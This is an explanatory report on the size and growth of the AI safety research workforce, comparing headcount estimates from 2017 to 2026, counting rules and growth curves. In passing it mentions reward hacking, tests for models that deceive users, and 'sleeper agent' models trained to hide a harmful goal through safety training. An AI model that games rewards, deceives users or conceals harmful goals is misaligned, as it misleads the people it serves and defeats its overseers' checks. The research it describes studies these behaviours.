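# The growth of the AI safety research workforce and its funding

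## What counts as AI safety work, and how growth is described

AI safety is work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These harms include AI systems acting against human interests in ways people can no longer stop, and people using AI to attack computer networks or build biological weapons. Technical AI safety is research on the AI systems themselves, for example on how to make a system pursue the goals its developers intend (alignment) or how to work out what happens inside it (interpretability). AI governance is research, policy work and advocacy on how governments and companies should regulate and manage AI.

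AI safety is a young field. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about human-level AI as a threat to humanity's existence. In 2016, the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned that worry into a technical agenda of five problems. One was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Since then the field has gained paid jobs, training programmes and funders, and several people have tried to estimate how many people work in it and how fast that number is rising. Their estimates vary a lot, partly because the data are poor and partly because they use different definitions of "AI safety".

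### The work and the employers

Technical jobs range from empirical to theoretical, according to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Empirical researchers experiment on current models, which involves a lot of programming. They might design and run a test for whether a model deceives its users, then look for a way to train the behaviour out. Others study how to keep a model from doing damage even if it is unsafe (known as control), or how to supervise a model whose work people can't easily check. There are fewer theoretical jobs, in which researchers reason about systems that don't exist yet, prove theorems, and look for properties that a safe algorithm would need.

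Governance researchers work out which specific policies would reduce the largest risks, and whether those policies could be passed and enforced. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* also counts forecasting as governance research, along with technical studies that policymakers need, such as how to govern the computing power used to train AI. Its example is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. CSET's staff began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers were thinking about AI, and later testified to Congress on hardware controls.

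Four kinds of organization employ people to work on AI safety. Frontier AI companies (those that develop the most capable models), such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have their own safety teams. Nonprofits include METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and MIT have research groups. Governments have set up institutes, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues published in July 2026, has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from all four kinds of organization.

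Technical and governance work overlap. 80,000 Hours lists the US center among its governance employers, but much of the center's work is evaluating frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. People who run those evaluations do technical research for a governance purpose. Anyone who counts the two groups separately has to assign these people to one of them, and there is no agreed rule for which.

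### Where a count draws its lines

Anyone counting AI safety work has to decide which risks qualify. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus on this in practice. They describe a "Safety Conception", on which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from AI, and a "Catastrophic Conception", on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. They argue that many researchers endorse the Safety Conception when they define the field but apply the Catastrophic Conception when they decide whose work belongs. Research on biased algorithms, privacy or misinformation counts under the Safety Conception but is marginal under the Catastrophic Conception.

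Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the Safety Conception is better because it explains what the field's central and neglected topics have in common. They also expect it to lead to less harm, because people would judge each project on its merits. Their argument is about priorities and which experts policymakers should hear, and it is weaker when applied to a headcount. If a total combines people who study loss of control with people who audit credit-scoring systems, readers can't tell from a doubling which group grew.

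Published definitions fall at different points along this range. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research trends, deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few bad side effects. This includes bias and explainability, but not most work on privacy. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the peer-reviewed literature, found a wide range of risks under study and argues against equating the field with existential risk. Its peer-reviewed sample leaves out the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers who worry about misaligned AI discuss their work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm where no attacker is present, so defending a model against malicious users would fall under security.

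*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), an estimate for 80,000 Hours, uses a narrow definition of AI safety work. Hilton counted only work aimed directly at existential risk and left out work on other AI harms, even where it might help indirectly.

The definition of AI safety work also changes over time. In their 2026 agenda, Bengio and colleagues made "societal resilience" a fourth main area of technical safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control. It includes work such as patching vulnerable software faster and screening commercial DNA orders. Someone using this broader definition to count the workforce could add people who had been doing the same job for years, and the field would appear to have grown.

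The easy way to count by employer is to add up the staff of organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, but this includes some people who do other work and misses many relevant researchers employed elsewhere. 80,000 Hours points out that much useful academic work, for instance on interpretability, isn't labelled "safety". ETO instead classifies articles by subject, regardless of who employs the author. This misses people who don't publish, and ETO's definition also tends to exclude most public policy research.

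Hilton's estimates show how much counting academic work can matter. He estimated the number of technical researchers in three ways, using the same definition each time. A database of organisations and their staff gave a mean of 196, a list compiled by someone else gave 267, and the method that included an explicit estimate of relevant academic work gave 580. Academic work is the obvious explanation for the higher figure, but it may not account for the whole gap because the methods also differ in other respects.

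The standard way to count people who do safety work for part of their time, or whose work is only partly relevant, is in full-time equivalents (FTE). The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international standard for research statistics, defines a person's FTE as the hours they actually spend on research in a year divided by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in a year. Someone who spends 40% of a full-time job on research for half the year counts as 0.2 FTE. No one can count as more than 1 FTE, however many posts they hold.

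A headcount treats each contributor as one person, regardless of hours. The OECD recommends collecting both headcounts and full-time equivalents (FTE), because a headcount overstates the effort of people who do a little research on the side, and a count of only full-time researchers leaves that effort out. It also advises excluding anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year.

These rules still leave judgement calls. Hilton excluded people who were training for the field but not yet working in it, and engineers who build AI systems mainly for other purposes, even if safety researchers might use them. He estimated support staff separately, at very roughly 800, twice his figure for people doing the work directly. The OECD would include an accountant who works for one research team but exclude the accounts department of the whole institution. Counts of the wider AI workforce have similar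 problems. According to CSET's *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, existing measures often group together AI-related roles that require quite different skills.

A university researcher who works on language models might spend half of each week on alignment methods and the other half on making models more accurate.

| Counting rule | What the researcher adds |
| --- | --- |
| Staff of self-described AI safety organisations | 0 |
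| Headcount of everyone above 0.1 FTE | 1 |
| FTEs, any harm from AI | 0.5 |
| FTEs, direct work on existential risk (Hilton) | 0.5 or 0, depending on what the alignment methods are for |
| Articles on AI safety (ETO) | No people; one for each alignment paper |

None of these rules is a mistake, but depending on the rule, a thousand such researchers would add 0, 500 or 1,000 to the field's estimated size. A reader who saw only the total couldn't tell which rule had produced it.

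If a count always includes 60% of the field, it understates the total but still gives the correct growth rate. The growth rate is wrong if that share changes, for example because universities take up alignment faster than the listed organisations hire, or because the researchers doing the count get better at finding organisations.

### Stocks, flows and three shapes of growth

The number of people in the field on a given date is a stock, and the people who enter or leave during a year are flows. Next year's stock is this year's stock plus those who enter, minus those who leave. A field of 100 people that gains 40 and loses 15 ends the year at 125, as does one that gains 25 and loses nobody, but only the first could grow faster by retaining more people. The graduates of a training programme are a flow, and adding up ten years of them overstates the stock, because some never take a job in the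 field and others leave it.

Suppose, then, that a field has 100 FTEs and a year later has 125. At least three different futures fit those two numbers.

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage:

N(t) = N₀(1 + g)ᵗ

Here N₀ is the starting number, g the annual growth rate and t the number of years. With g at 25%, a field of 100 people grows to 100 × 1.25⁴ ≈ 244 after four years. It adds 25 people in the first year, then 31, 39 and 49. A field would grow this way if each person in it brought in or trained a fixed number of newcomers each year.

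Linear growth is growth by a constant number, a:

N(t) = N₀ + at

A field that starts with 100 people and adds 25 every year has 200 after four years. A fixed number of training places, all filled each year, would produce this growth if nobody left. The annual growth rate falls from 25% in the first year to 14% in the fourth.

Logistic growth is the standard model of saturation, in which growth slows towards a ceiling, K:

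N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) × e^(−rt))

The constant r sets the growth rate while the field is small compared with the ceiling, and e is about 2.718. With a ceiling K of 500 and r at 0.288, the field has 221 people after four years. Net additions peak at about 36 people a year when the field reaches 250, half the ceiling. The supply of jobs, money, or people suited to the work might set the ceiling.

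| Years from start | Exponential | Linear | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | 156 | 150 | 154 |
| 4 | 244 | 200 | 221 |
| 10 | 931 | 350 | 408 |
| 20 | 8,674 | 600 | 494 |

After two years the curves differ by six people. No count of AI safety workers is close to that precise (Hilton gave a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000 around his total of 400), so a short run of data can't show which curve the field is following.

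An annual growth rate doesn't show that growth is exponential either, because an average rate can be calculated from any two counts by dividing the later by the earlier, taking the t-th root, where t is the number of years between them, and subtracting one. The linear field above grew from 100 to 200 in four years, which averages 19% a year, but its growth isn't exponential. Doubling time, the time a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double, requires the same caution. It equals ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm and g is the annual growth rate, which gives 3.1 years at 25% growth and 7.3 years at 10%. Under exponential growth every doubling takes equally long, whereas the linear field needs four years for its first doubling and eight for its second.

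The shape of the growth curve matters because it determines how much research each further year adds. Ignoring people who join partway through, the year that begins at the ten-year mark in the table adds 931 person-years of work if growth is exponential, 408 if it is logistic and 350 if it is linear. One argument for slowing AI development is that it gives safety researchers more time before the most dangerous systems arrive. Extra time late on adds far more research if the field is still compounding than if it has levelled off. Person-years are only a rough measure of progress, since newcomers need training and some problems can't be solved faster by adding people. A slowdown might also change the curve itself, if the speed of AI progress is part of what draws people into the field.

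## Headcount estimates from the late 2010s to 2026

The earliest estimates of the field's size are rough, and some are retrospective. In a 2022 Twitter thread arguing against the idea that AI safety already had enough people, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd estimated that there were about 30 researchers in 2017 and about 100 in 2022. He based the 2022 figure on about ten groups of about ten researchers each. Vox reported that about 50 people in the world were working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020. One speaker estimated that fewer than 100 people were working full-time on technical alignment in 2021.

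These numbers are consistent, but they are all round, and the people who gave them may have relied on the same informal knowledge of a small community. A looser definition gives a much higher number. In 2021 effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members. About 450 of them worked on AI safety, more than four times the estimate for technical alignment that year. The extra people were presumably in governance, operations and other supporting jobs, or did some safety work alongside something else.

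Later reconstructions don't help much. Stephen McAleese, who has counted the field twice, built a model in 2025 that implies about 50 FTEs in 2015. Someone who was around at the time guessed that at most 30 people were doing research on existential risk from AI, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His model assumes that every organisation has had its present staff since it opened, so it includes Google DeepMind's 2025 safety researchers in the total from 2010 onwards. It gives more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, whereas an earlier model of his gave fewer than 50. There were probably a few dozen full-time researchers in the middle and late 2010s, but nobody has the records to be more exact.

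### Counts from 2022 and 2023

Two informal estimates in 2022 put the number of people working full-time on technical research at 100 to 200 and at about 150. That year, 80,000 Hours used AI Watch, a database of people and organisations, to estimate that the whole field had about 300 people, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. One critic noticed that the database left out several researchers who were already mentoring newcomers, and apparently whole organisations, such as the Alignment Research Center and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

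McAleese made his first count in the same year. He defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excluded work on algorithmic bias and the safety of self-driving cars. He listed organisations and estimated how many people at each did this work. His sources, from most to least trusted, were web pages listing an organisation's researchers, information from people who worked there, the names on its papers and posts, and LinkedIn's staff figures. He estimated that there were about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

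More than a quarter of the technical researchers in McAleese's estimate came from outside his list of employers. He had originally added a number for people who posted on the AI Alignment Forum, but a reader pointed out that four or five of the forum's top authors were already counted under their employers. He then looked up everyone who had posted there in roughly the previous six months and arrived at about 80 "other" researchers. These were independents, academics and people in training programmes such as MATS, a fellowship for new researchers. Hilton's definition excluded trainees.

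McAleese considered his non-technical figure less accurate than his technical one because non-technical work is harder to define. His first version came to 93, but a reader who knew several of the organisations argued that about 55 was closer. The reader said that two of the listed organisations had no full-time non-technical researchers and that CSET, which McAleese had down for 10, had only a few people who focused on AI safety. McAleese deleted the two organisations, added the funder Open Philanthropy, and cut Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, from 10 to 4. He left CSET at 10 because it had a productive core of about five researchers with many others around them. The reader still thought that was too high. Since one informed reader could cut the total by 40%, the estimate is accurate to the nearest hundred at best.

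Hilton published his estimate for 80,000 Hours in January 2023. The three methods he had used for technical work gave 151, 81 and 100 FTEs for governance and strategy. He combined the three figures for each kind of work using a geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which reduces the effect of one very high figure. The results are about 312 technical and 107 governance FTEs, close to the total of 400 that he reported. One method, which gave 267 technical and 81 governance FTEs, used McAleese's 2022 list with minor changes to how it categorised organisations. Because the two totals of 400 share this data, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

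Hilton spent about two days on the estimate because he didn't expect further work to improve it enough to affect anyone's decisions. His figure of 400 replaced 80,000 Hours' earlier figure of 300 in December 2022, and he said the change reflected a better estimate, not a notable rise in the number of researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* still gives 300 for 2022, along with 1,100 for 2025. The field grew by a factor of 2.75 over that period if Hilton's revised figure is the starting point, rather than almost quadrupling as the older figure implies.

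### McAleese's 2025 count

The 1,100 figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025). In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 FTEs worked on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical AI safety, which included governance, policy and advocacy. This is the most detailed count of the field so far, and other writers now rely on it.

McAleese searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. Ryan Kidd of MATS also shared data on organisations with him. McAleese then visited each organisation's website himself, looked at its team page, LinkedIn, its research and the people who wrote it, and made what he called an intuitive guess at the number of staff. For Anthropic and Google DeepMind, he worked partly from their research agendas and publications. For non-technical organisations,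 where often only some of the staff work on AI safety, he guessed the share who did. He then added up the estimates.

The technical list has 70 entries and 645 FTEs, of whom 620 were at organisations still active in 2025. The non-technical list has 45 entries and 489 FTEs. These are the largest entries on each:

| Technical list | FTEs | Non-technical list | FTEs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | European AI Office | 50 |
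| Anthropic | 40 | Centre for the Governance of AI | 40 |
| Apart Research | 40 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | 25 |
| METR | 31 | UK AI Security Institute | 25 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | CSET | 20 |
| Goodfire | 29 | Epoch AI | 20 |
| MATS | 20 | PauseAI | 20 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 | The Future Society | 18 |

McAleese posted the analysis in two places, and the totals differ slightly, though both versions give 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs to the nearest hundred. The other version has 604 active technical FTEs instead of 620, and 500 non-technical FTEs at 49 organisations instead of 489 at 45. One cause may be a duplicate entry for Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and appears in the list of 70 once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. After a reader spotted the duplicate, McAleese said he would remove one of the rows. Deleting either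 row wouldn't by itself turn 620 into 604, so he probably changed other entries too.

McAleese's list contains a few mid-sized employers and many very small ones. More than half of the 70 technical entries have five FTEs or fewer, and together they make up only about a fifth of the total. If he missed a dozen groups of that size, his technical figure would be at most about 10% too low. A wrong guess about one large company's headcount could cause a larger error.

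Some of the people in the technical total don't do research. MATS (20 FTEs) trains researchers. Constellation (18), a research centre, runs a fellowship and an incubator for new organisations. Hilton would have put many of their staff in his separate estimate for supporting roles, so the 600 is not strictly comparable with his figure for technical work.

The breakdown by topic is less reliable than the total because McAleese gave each organisation only one topic. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, about a third of the list's total for that topic. But Anthropic's safety researchers also do other work. For instance, they have trained "sleeper agent" models, which hide a harmful goal, to test whether standard safety training removes it.

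### Objections to the 2025 count

McAleese published his whole list, so people at the organisations could check their own rows. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI called the list's entry of 10 for the center a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had passed 40 people, compared with 30 on the list.

By contrast, a staff member at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, thought the estimate for the centre was too high. Its 25 FTEs covered a wide range of work on AI ethics, governance and the humanities, and perhaps a quarter of that work was relevant to governing the most advanced AI. The staff member expected that other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute (15 FTEs), had been overcounted in the same way. McAleese accepted that he might have overestimated in some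 cases and offered to lower the Leverhulme figure.

These corrections would add 8 FTEs for the Center for Human-Compatible AI and at least 10 for Google DeepMind. They would remove about 19 for the Leverhulme Centre and 10 for the duplicate Apart Research row, so the total would fall by only about 11.

The more serious objection was that the list left people out. The researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI argued that McAleese had really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations", and expected such a count to miss more people, especially in universities, than it wrongly included. McAleese said he totally agreed and might add an "other" category to reduce the problem.

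About 15 of the entries on McAleese's list are university groups, with roughly 130 FTEs between them, and several of those groups don't have "safety" in their names. That total is much smaller than Hilton's figure of 580, which included academic work. Hilton's interval of 125 to 1,848 is too wide to show how many academics McAleese missed, but his figure makes an undercount of several hundred quite plausible.

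The researcher from Berkeley pointed out that the technical list was also missing several Chinese groups, including a Beijing laboratory with "AI safety" in its web address. The list contains one Chinese group, a team of 10 at Peking University, and the non-technical list has a few more. McAleese replied that he had tried to find as many organisations as possible and asked for names to add. He gave much the same answer to a reader who thought he had left out dozens of organisations that did at least some AI safety work.

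Several readers thought the figures for the AI companies were too low. McAleese explained that he had counted only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a few such teams. He said his figures might be out of date because both companies were growing fast, and acknowledged that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. Outsiders have no practical way to find out how many hours those employees spend on it.

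One reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. McAleese had raised his figures for past years each time he revised them, which suggested that he kept finding people who had been in the field for years. If that pattern continued, the reader reckoned, the true technical count for 2025 would be 50 to 100% higher than McAleese's, or 900 to 1,200. McAleese agreed that he had added more organisations, but said that a change in his model had also raised the figures. His 2022 model assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding, while his 2025 model assumed it had its current staff from the start, which would produce higher numbers for past years even with an identical list of organisations. The reader's correction is therefore probably too big, although some undercount still seems likely.

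### Staff at companies and government institutes

A newer estimate for the largest AI companies is much higher than McAleese's. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made what she called "a rough estimate" of their safety staffing in her March column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, about 373 people work full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees.

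McAleese's two lists include 105 FTEs at the same companies: 40 at Anthropic, 40 at Google DeepMind, 25 at OpenAI and none at xAI. Replacing his number with Olson's would raise the field's total from 1,100 to about 1,370. Hiring in the six months between the two counts might explain some of the difference, but these teams are unlikely to have more than tripled in that time. Most of the difference probably comes from counting different kinds of employees as safety staff. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define a safety role, and that alignment research, policy, trust and safety (enforcing rules on how customers use a product) and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) are different jobs.

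OpenAI is the clearest example of how much these numbers can vary. In 2022 McAleese estimated that it had 10 safety researchers, revising an earlier figure of 5. The following year Jan Leike, who co-led the company's Superalignment team, said that team alone had about 20 people. By August 2024, nearly half of the staff who once focused on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) had left, according to a former researcher cited in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). McAleese's 2025 list has 15 technical and 10 non-technical FTEs at OpenAI. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

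Anyone who reads only the field's rising totals will miss how quickly safety staff can leave a company. But hiring can't explain all of the jump from 25 to 200 at OpenAI. The lower figure is an outsider's guess at the size of particular research teams, and the higher one almost certainly includes other kinds of work. Neither is a good estimate of how many people at OpenAI are trying to prevent catastrophic harm, and the true number may well be in between.

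Job adverts show how broadly companies now use the label "AI safety". According to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from October, LinkedIn's chief executive said that vacancies related to AI safety had risen by 91% in 12 months. The report's examples include a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, an Anthropic analyst who enforces usage rules (including those that protect children), and a Google strategist for child and family safety policy. A count limited to catastrophic harm would exclude most of these jobs. Vacancies also don't measure headcount, because a post can stay open for months and some adverts are for replacing people who have left.

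Government institutes are a bigger part of the field than in 2022, when the ones on McAleese's list didn't yet exist. He counted 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, the most of any employer across the two lists. The European AI Office, which is responsible for applying the EU's AI law, has 50 FTEs, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. Together these three bodies have 135 FTEs, about 12% of the whole count.

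McAleese split the British institute between his two lists but put the American center entirely on the non-technical one. Moving the center's 10 people to the technical list would hardly change either total. The bigger uncertainty is how many of the European AI Office's staff work on severe risks, since the law also covers many ordinary uses of AI. If only a quarter do, as at the Leverhulme Centre, the office's entry would fall from 50 to about 13.

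### Estimates for 2026

Nobody seems to have published a field-wide count for 2026 like McAleese's for 2025. The nearest thing is a judgement by 80,000 Hours that "a few thousand" people now work on major risks from AI, though not all of them focus on the risk its article is about, AI systems that might seek power for themselves. 80,000 Hours thinks the 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. In February, Qureshi (2026) repeated the "few thousand" figure for 80,000 Hours in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, but applied it to people who focus on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence.

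80,000 Hours does not show how it calculated this, and its criticism of the 1,100 estimate is slightly too strong, given that McAleese's list includes university groups. Even so, its figure is plausible under a broad definition. Replacing the company entries in the 1,100 with Olson's number, then adding several hundred academics and the Chinese groups missing from the list, gives a total of around 2,000 before counting part-time work elsewhere. That would still be a small field. Qureshi compares it with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees, and the World Health Organization, which has more than 8,000. McAleese has suggested, from a rough comparison with past technical projects, that a problem like this needs at least a few thousand people.

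A stricter definition of the field gives a much smaller headcount. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026), in *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, argued in June that much of the AI safety community does indirect work, such as capability evaluations, risk assessment, control and policy, rather than work on alignment itself. They weren't necessarily calling this a mistake, and neither works on alignment themselves. They also allowed that some work on making current models behave well might help align far more capable ones.

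Applying their distinction to McAleese's lists would remove all of the roughly 500 non-technical FTEs. It would also remove 100 technical FTEs at the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research, which he classed as evaluations, and 10 at Redwood Research, which he classed as control. About 510 would remain, many of whom work on interpretability, securing models against attack or running training programmes. The number working directly on how to align highly capable AI could easily be in the low hundreds or below.

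The main estimates range from about 30 to a few thousand:

| Date | Source | Who counts | Method | Number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Todd, looking back in 2022 | AI safety researchers | Not stated | About 30 |
| 2020 | Vox | Full-time technical researchers | Not stated | About 50 |
| 2022 | Todd | AI safety researchers | Ten groups of ten | About 100 |
| 2022 | McAleese | FTEs reducing existential risk | List of organisations, plus forum authors checked by hand | 300 technical, 100 non-technical |
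| January 2023 | Hilton | FTEs working directly on existential risk | Geometric mean of three estimates | 400 (200 to 1,000) |
| September 2025 | McAleese | FTEs at AI safety organisations | Organisations found by web search and an AI tool, staff guessed from public pages | 600 technical, 500 non-technical |
| February 2026 | Qureshi, for 80,000 Hours | People focused on the most important AI risks | Not stated | A few thousand |
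| March 2026 | Olson | Full-time safety staff at four companies | Not stated | About 373 |

Only two of these rows, McAleese's 2022 and 2025 counts, come from the same person using a similar method. The total rose from 400 to 1,100, but he changed what he was counting. The 2022 definition was limited to existential risk. The 2025 technical list covers several kinds of risk, including misuse as well as misalignment, and the non-technical list includes the AI Now Institute, which is best known for its work on how AI affects society today. He also had a better search tool in 2025. These changes would tend to raise the 2025 total, but the 2025 list has no equivalent of the 80 or so independents, academics and trainees he found in 2022 by going through forum authors. It names only a couple of people who work alone.

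Nearly all of the apparent growth at the Leverhulme Centre came from a change of definition, as McAleese counted more of the people who were already doing other kinds of work on AI. He put the centre at 4 researchers in 2022, after readers had objected to his first figures, and at 25 in 2025. A member of the centre's staff then said that about a quarter of the 25 were relevant, or about 6 people.

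Organisations founded after 2022 are better evidence of growth, because McAleese can't have overlooked them in his 2022 count. His 2025 list includes about 240 technical and about 195 non-technical FTEs at organisations he dates to 2023 or later. Together they make up roughly 435 people, which is more than his entire 2022 count and about 60% of the rise since then. Some of them moved from older organisations, so the number of newcomers is lower. The other 40% or so of the rise is a mixture of hiring at older organisations, more thorough searching and a looser definition, and his lists don't show how much each contributed.

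## Growth rates, and whether the curve is exponential, linear or saturating

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese fitted a curve to his data and found that technical FTEs had been growing by 21% a year. His headcounts give a higher rate of 26% a year, from about 300 technical FTEs in 2022 to 600 in 2025. Over the same period, non-technical FTEs rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, and the total rose from 400 to 1,100, or 40% a year.

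Other people's figures widen the range further. According to 80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the field grew by 3,000% between 2017 and 2025, from a few dozen full-time workers to over a thousand. That is about 54% a year.

| Basis | Period | Who | Growth per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McAleese's 2022 curve | 2000–2022 | Technical researchers | 28% | 2.8 years |
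| McAleese's 2025 curve | 2010–2025 | Technical FTEs | 21% | 3.6 years |
| McAleese's two counts | 2022–2025 | Technical FTEs | 26% | 3.0 years |
| McAleese's two counts | 2022–2025 | Non-technical FTEs | 71% | 1.3 years |
| McAleese's two counts | 2022–2025 | All FTEs | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Todd's two estimates | 2017–2022 | Researchers | 27% | 2.9 years |
| 80,000 Hours | 2017–2025 | Everyone working full-time | 54% | 1.6 years |

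In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that "deployed research talent" was growing 25% a year, more slowly than applications to mentor or train at MATS. This isn't a separate measurement, because *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a post from March 2026, quotes Kidd giving roughly the same number and crediting McAleese's analysis for it. Kidd added that the field seemed to be growing exponentially "as far as we can tell".

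The 54% is too high because 80,000 Hours compared two different groups. Its 2017 figure, from Todd, was about 30 researchers. Its later figures are from McAleese, and nearly half of McAleese's 1,100 do governance, policy or advocacy. Growth from 30 to the 600 technical FTEs would be 45% a year. Even that rate depends heavily on the starting number, which is a round guess about a very small group.

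The 71% growth rate for non-technical work has the same weakness. One of McAleese's readers suggested a starting figure of about 55 people in 2022, which would give growth of 109% a year.

For technical work, by contrast, the comparison between the two counts probably understates growth. The 2022 figure includes about 80 people from outside the listed organisations, and the 2025 figure has no equivalent. Without them, the staff of listed organisations grew from about 220 to 600, or 40% a year, though some of that growth is due to better searching.

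### Back-projection

The gap between 21% and the higher rates comes mainly from different ways of estimating an organisation's past headcount from its current headcount and founding date. McAleese's 2022 model assumed that each organisation grew linearly from one person, whereas his 2025 model assumed that it had its current headcount from the start.

Suppose a field consists of two organisations, one founded in 2015 and the other in 2020, and each has 20 staff in 2025. The two methods give these totals:

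| Year | Present staff in every year | Straight line from one person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 20 | 1 |
| 2020 | 40 | 11.5 |
| 2025 | 40 | 40 |

The first method gives a growth rate of 7% a year from 2015 to 2025 and the second gives 45%, although both use the same organisations, founding dates and current staff. The shape of the curve also depends on the method, because growth stops in 2020 under the first but continues at 28% a year from 2020 to 2025 under the second.

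McAleese's 2025 method is the one that gives 7% in this example. His corrected list includes founding dates, so anyone can rebuild the series behind his curve by adding up the staff of the organisations that existed in each year:

| Year | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 2015 | 56 | 49 | 105 |
| 2017 | 110 | 114 | 224 |
| 2020 | 154 | 227 | 381 |
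| 2022 | 386 | 294 | 680 |
| 2023 | 522 | 382 | 904 |
| 2025 | 604 | 489 | 1,093 |

A constant growth rate fitted to the technical figures for all 16 years is 21% a year, the same as McAleese reported. But the series grew by 12% a year from 2010 to 2020, 50% a year from 2020 to 2023, and 8% a year from 2023 to 2025. The 21% is an average over these periods, and it depends on when the series starts.

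The early figures are also far too high, at 224 people in 2017 instead of a few dozen. Starting from 224, the workforce grows 22% a year from 2017 to 2025, while 80,000 Hours' figures imply 54% a year over the same period.

McAleese's growth rates for organisations support this explanation. In his 2022 data, the number of technical organisations grew by 14% a year and the number of researchers by 28%. In his 2025 data, organisations grew faster, at 24%, but FTEs grew more slowly, at 21%. If organisations are multiplying faster and also hiring, the number of people in them should grow faster too. It didn't in the 2025 model because that model leaves out hiring and gives each organisation its full headcount from the start. But the two curves start in different years (2000 and 2010), so the change in method may not account for the whole difference.

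Back-projection can also make growth look too fast, because it misses organisations that closed before anyone made a list. McAleese's technical list includes three that closed, all in 2024, and his non-technical list doesn't record closures. The method also can't show a team shrinking. It gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs in every year from 2016 onwards, although its Superalignment team alone had about 20 people in 2023. These errors are probably smaller than the one from giving young organisations their 2025 staff numbers, since McAleese and his readers would have remembered most of the larger groups that closed.

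### How much of the rise since 2022 is growth

McAleese counted 400 people in 2022, but projecting his 2025 list back to that year gives 680. The extra 280 FTEs are at organisations that, by his dates, already existed in 2022. Some of those people worked there at the time, and he either missed them or left them out under his narrower definition. The rest joined later.

If all 280 were already working in the field, the field grew from 680 to about 1,100 people, or 17% a year. If none were, it grew from 400, or 40% a year. If half were, it grew about 26% a year.

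There is good evidence that many were already there. McAleese's 2022 list had 20 technical organisations, but his 2025 list has 39 that he dates to 2022 or earlier, so he later found or decided to include about 20 more. Older organisations have also hired, though. He put Epoch AI at 4 people in 2022, and it has 25 across his two lists in 2025. A growth rate in the middle of the range, around 25%, seems more likely than either end, but even the ends are approximate because about 80 people had no listed employer in 2022.

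The 40% growth rate could still be right if each count missed the same share of the field, but that is unlikely because McAleese used a better search tool and a broader definition in 2025. If his next revision raises the 2025 figure, as earlier revisions did for past years, the current estimate of growth will look too low, unless the 2022 figures rise by the same proportion.

McAleese's 2022 model forecast 484 technical FTEs for 2025. When he tested it against a new count, he found 620, or 604 after corrections. This looks like evidence that the field grew faster than expected. The model's curve passed through about 230 people in 2022, close to his count for listed organisations alone. Reaching 604 from there requires growth of 38% a year, instead of the 28% he had forecast.

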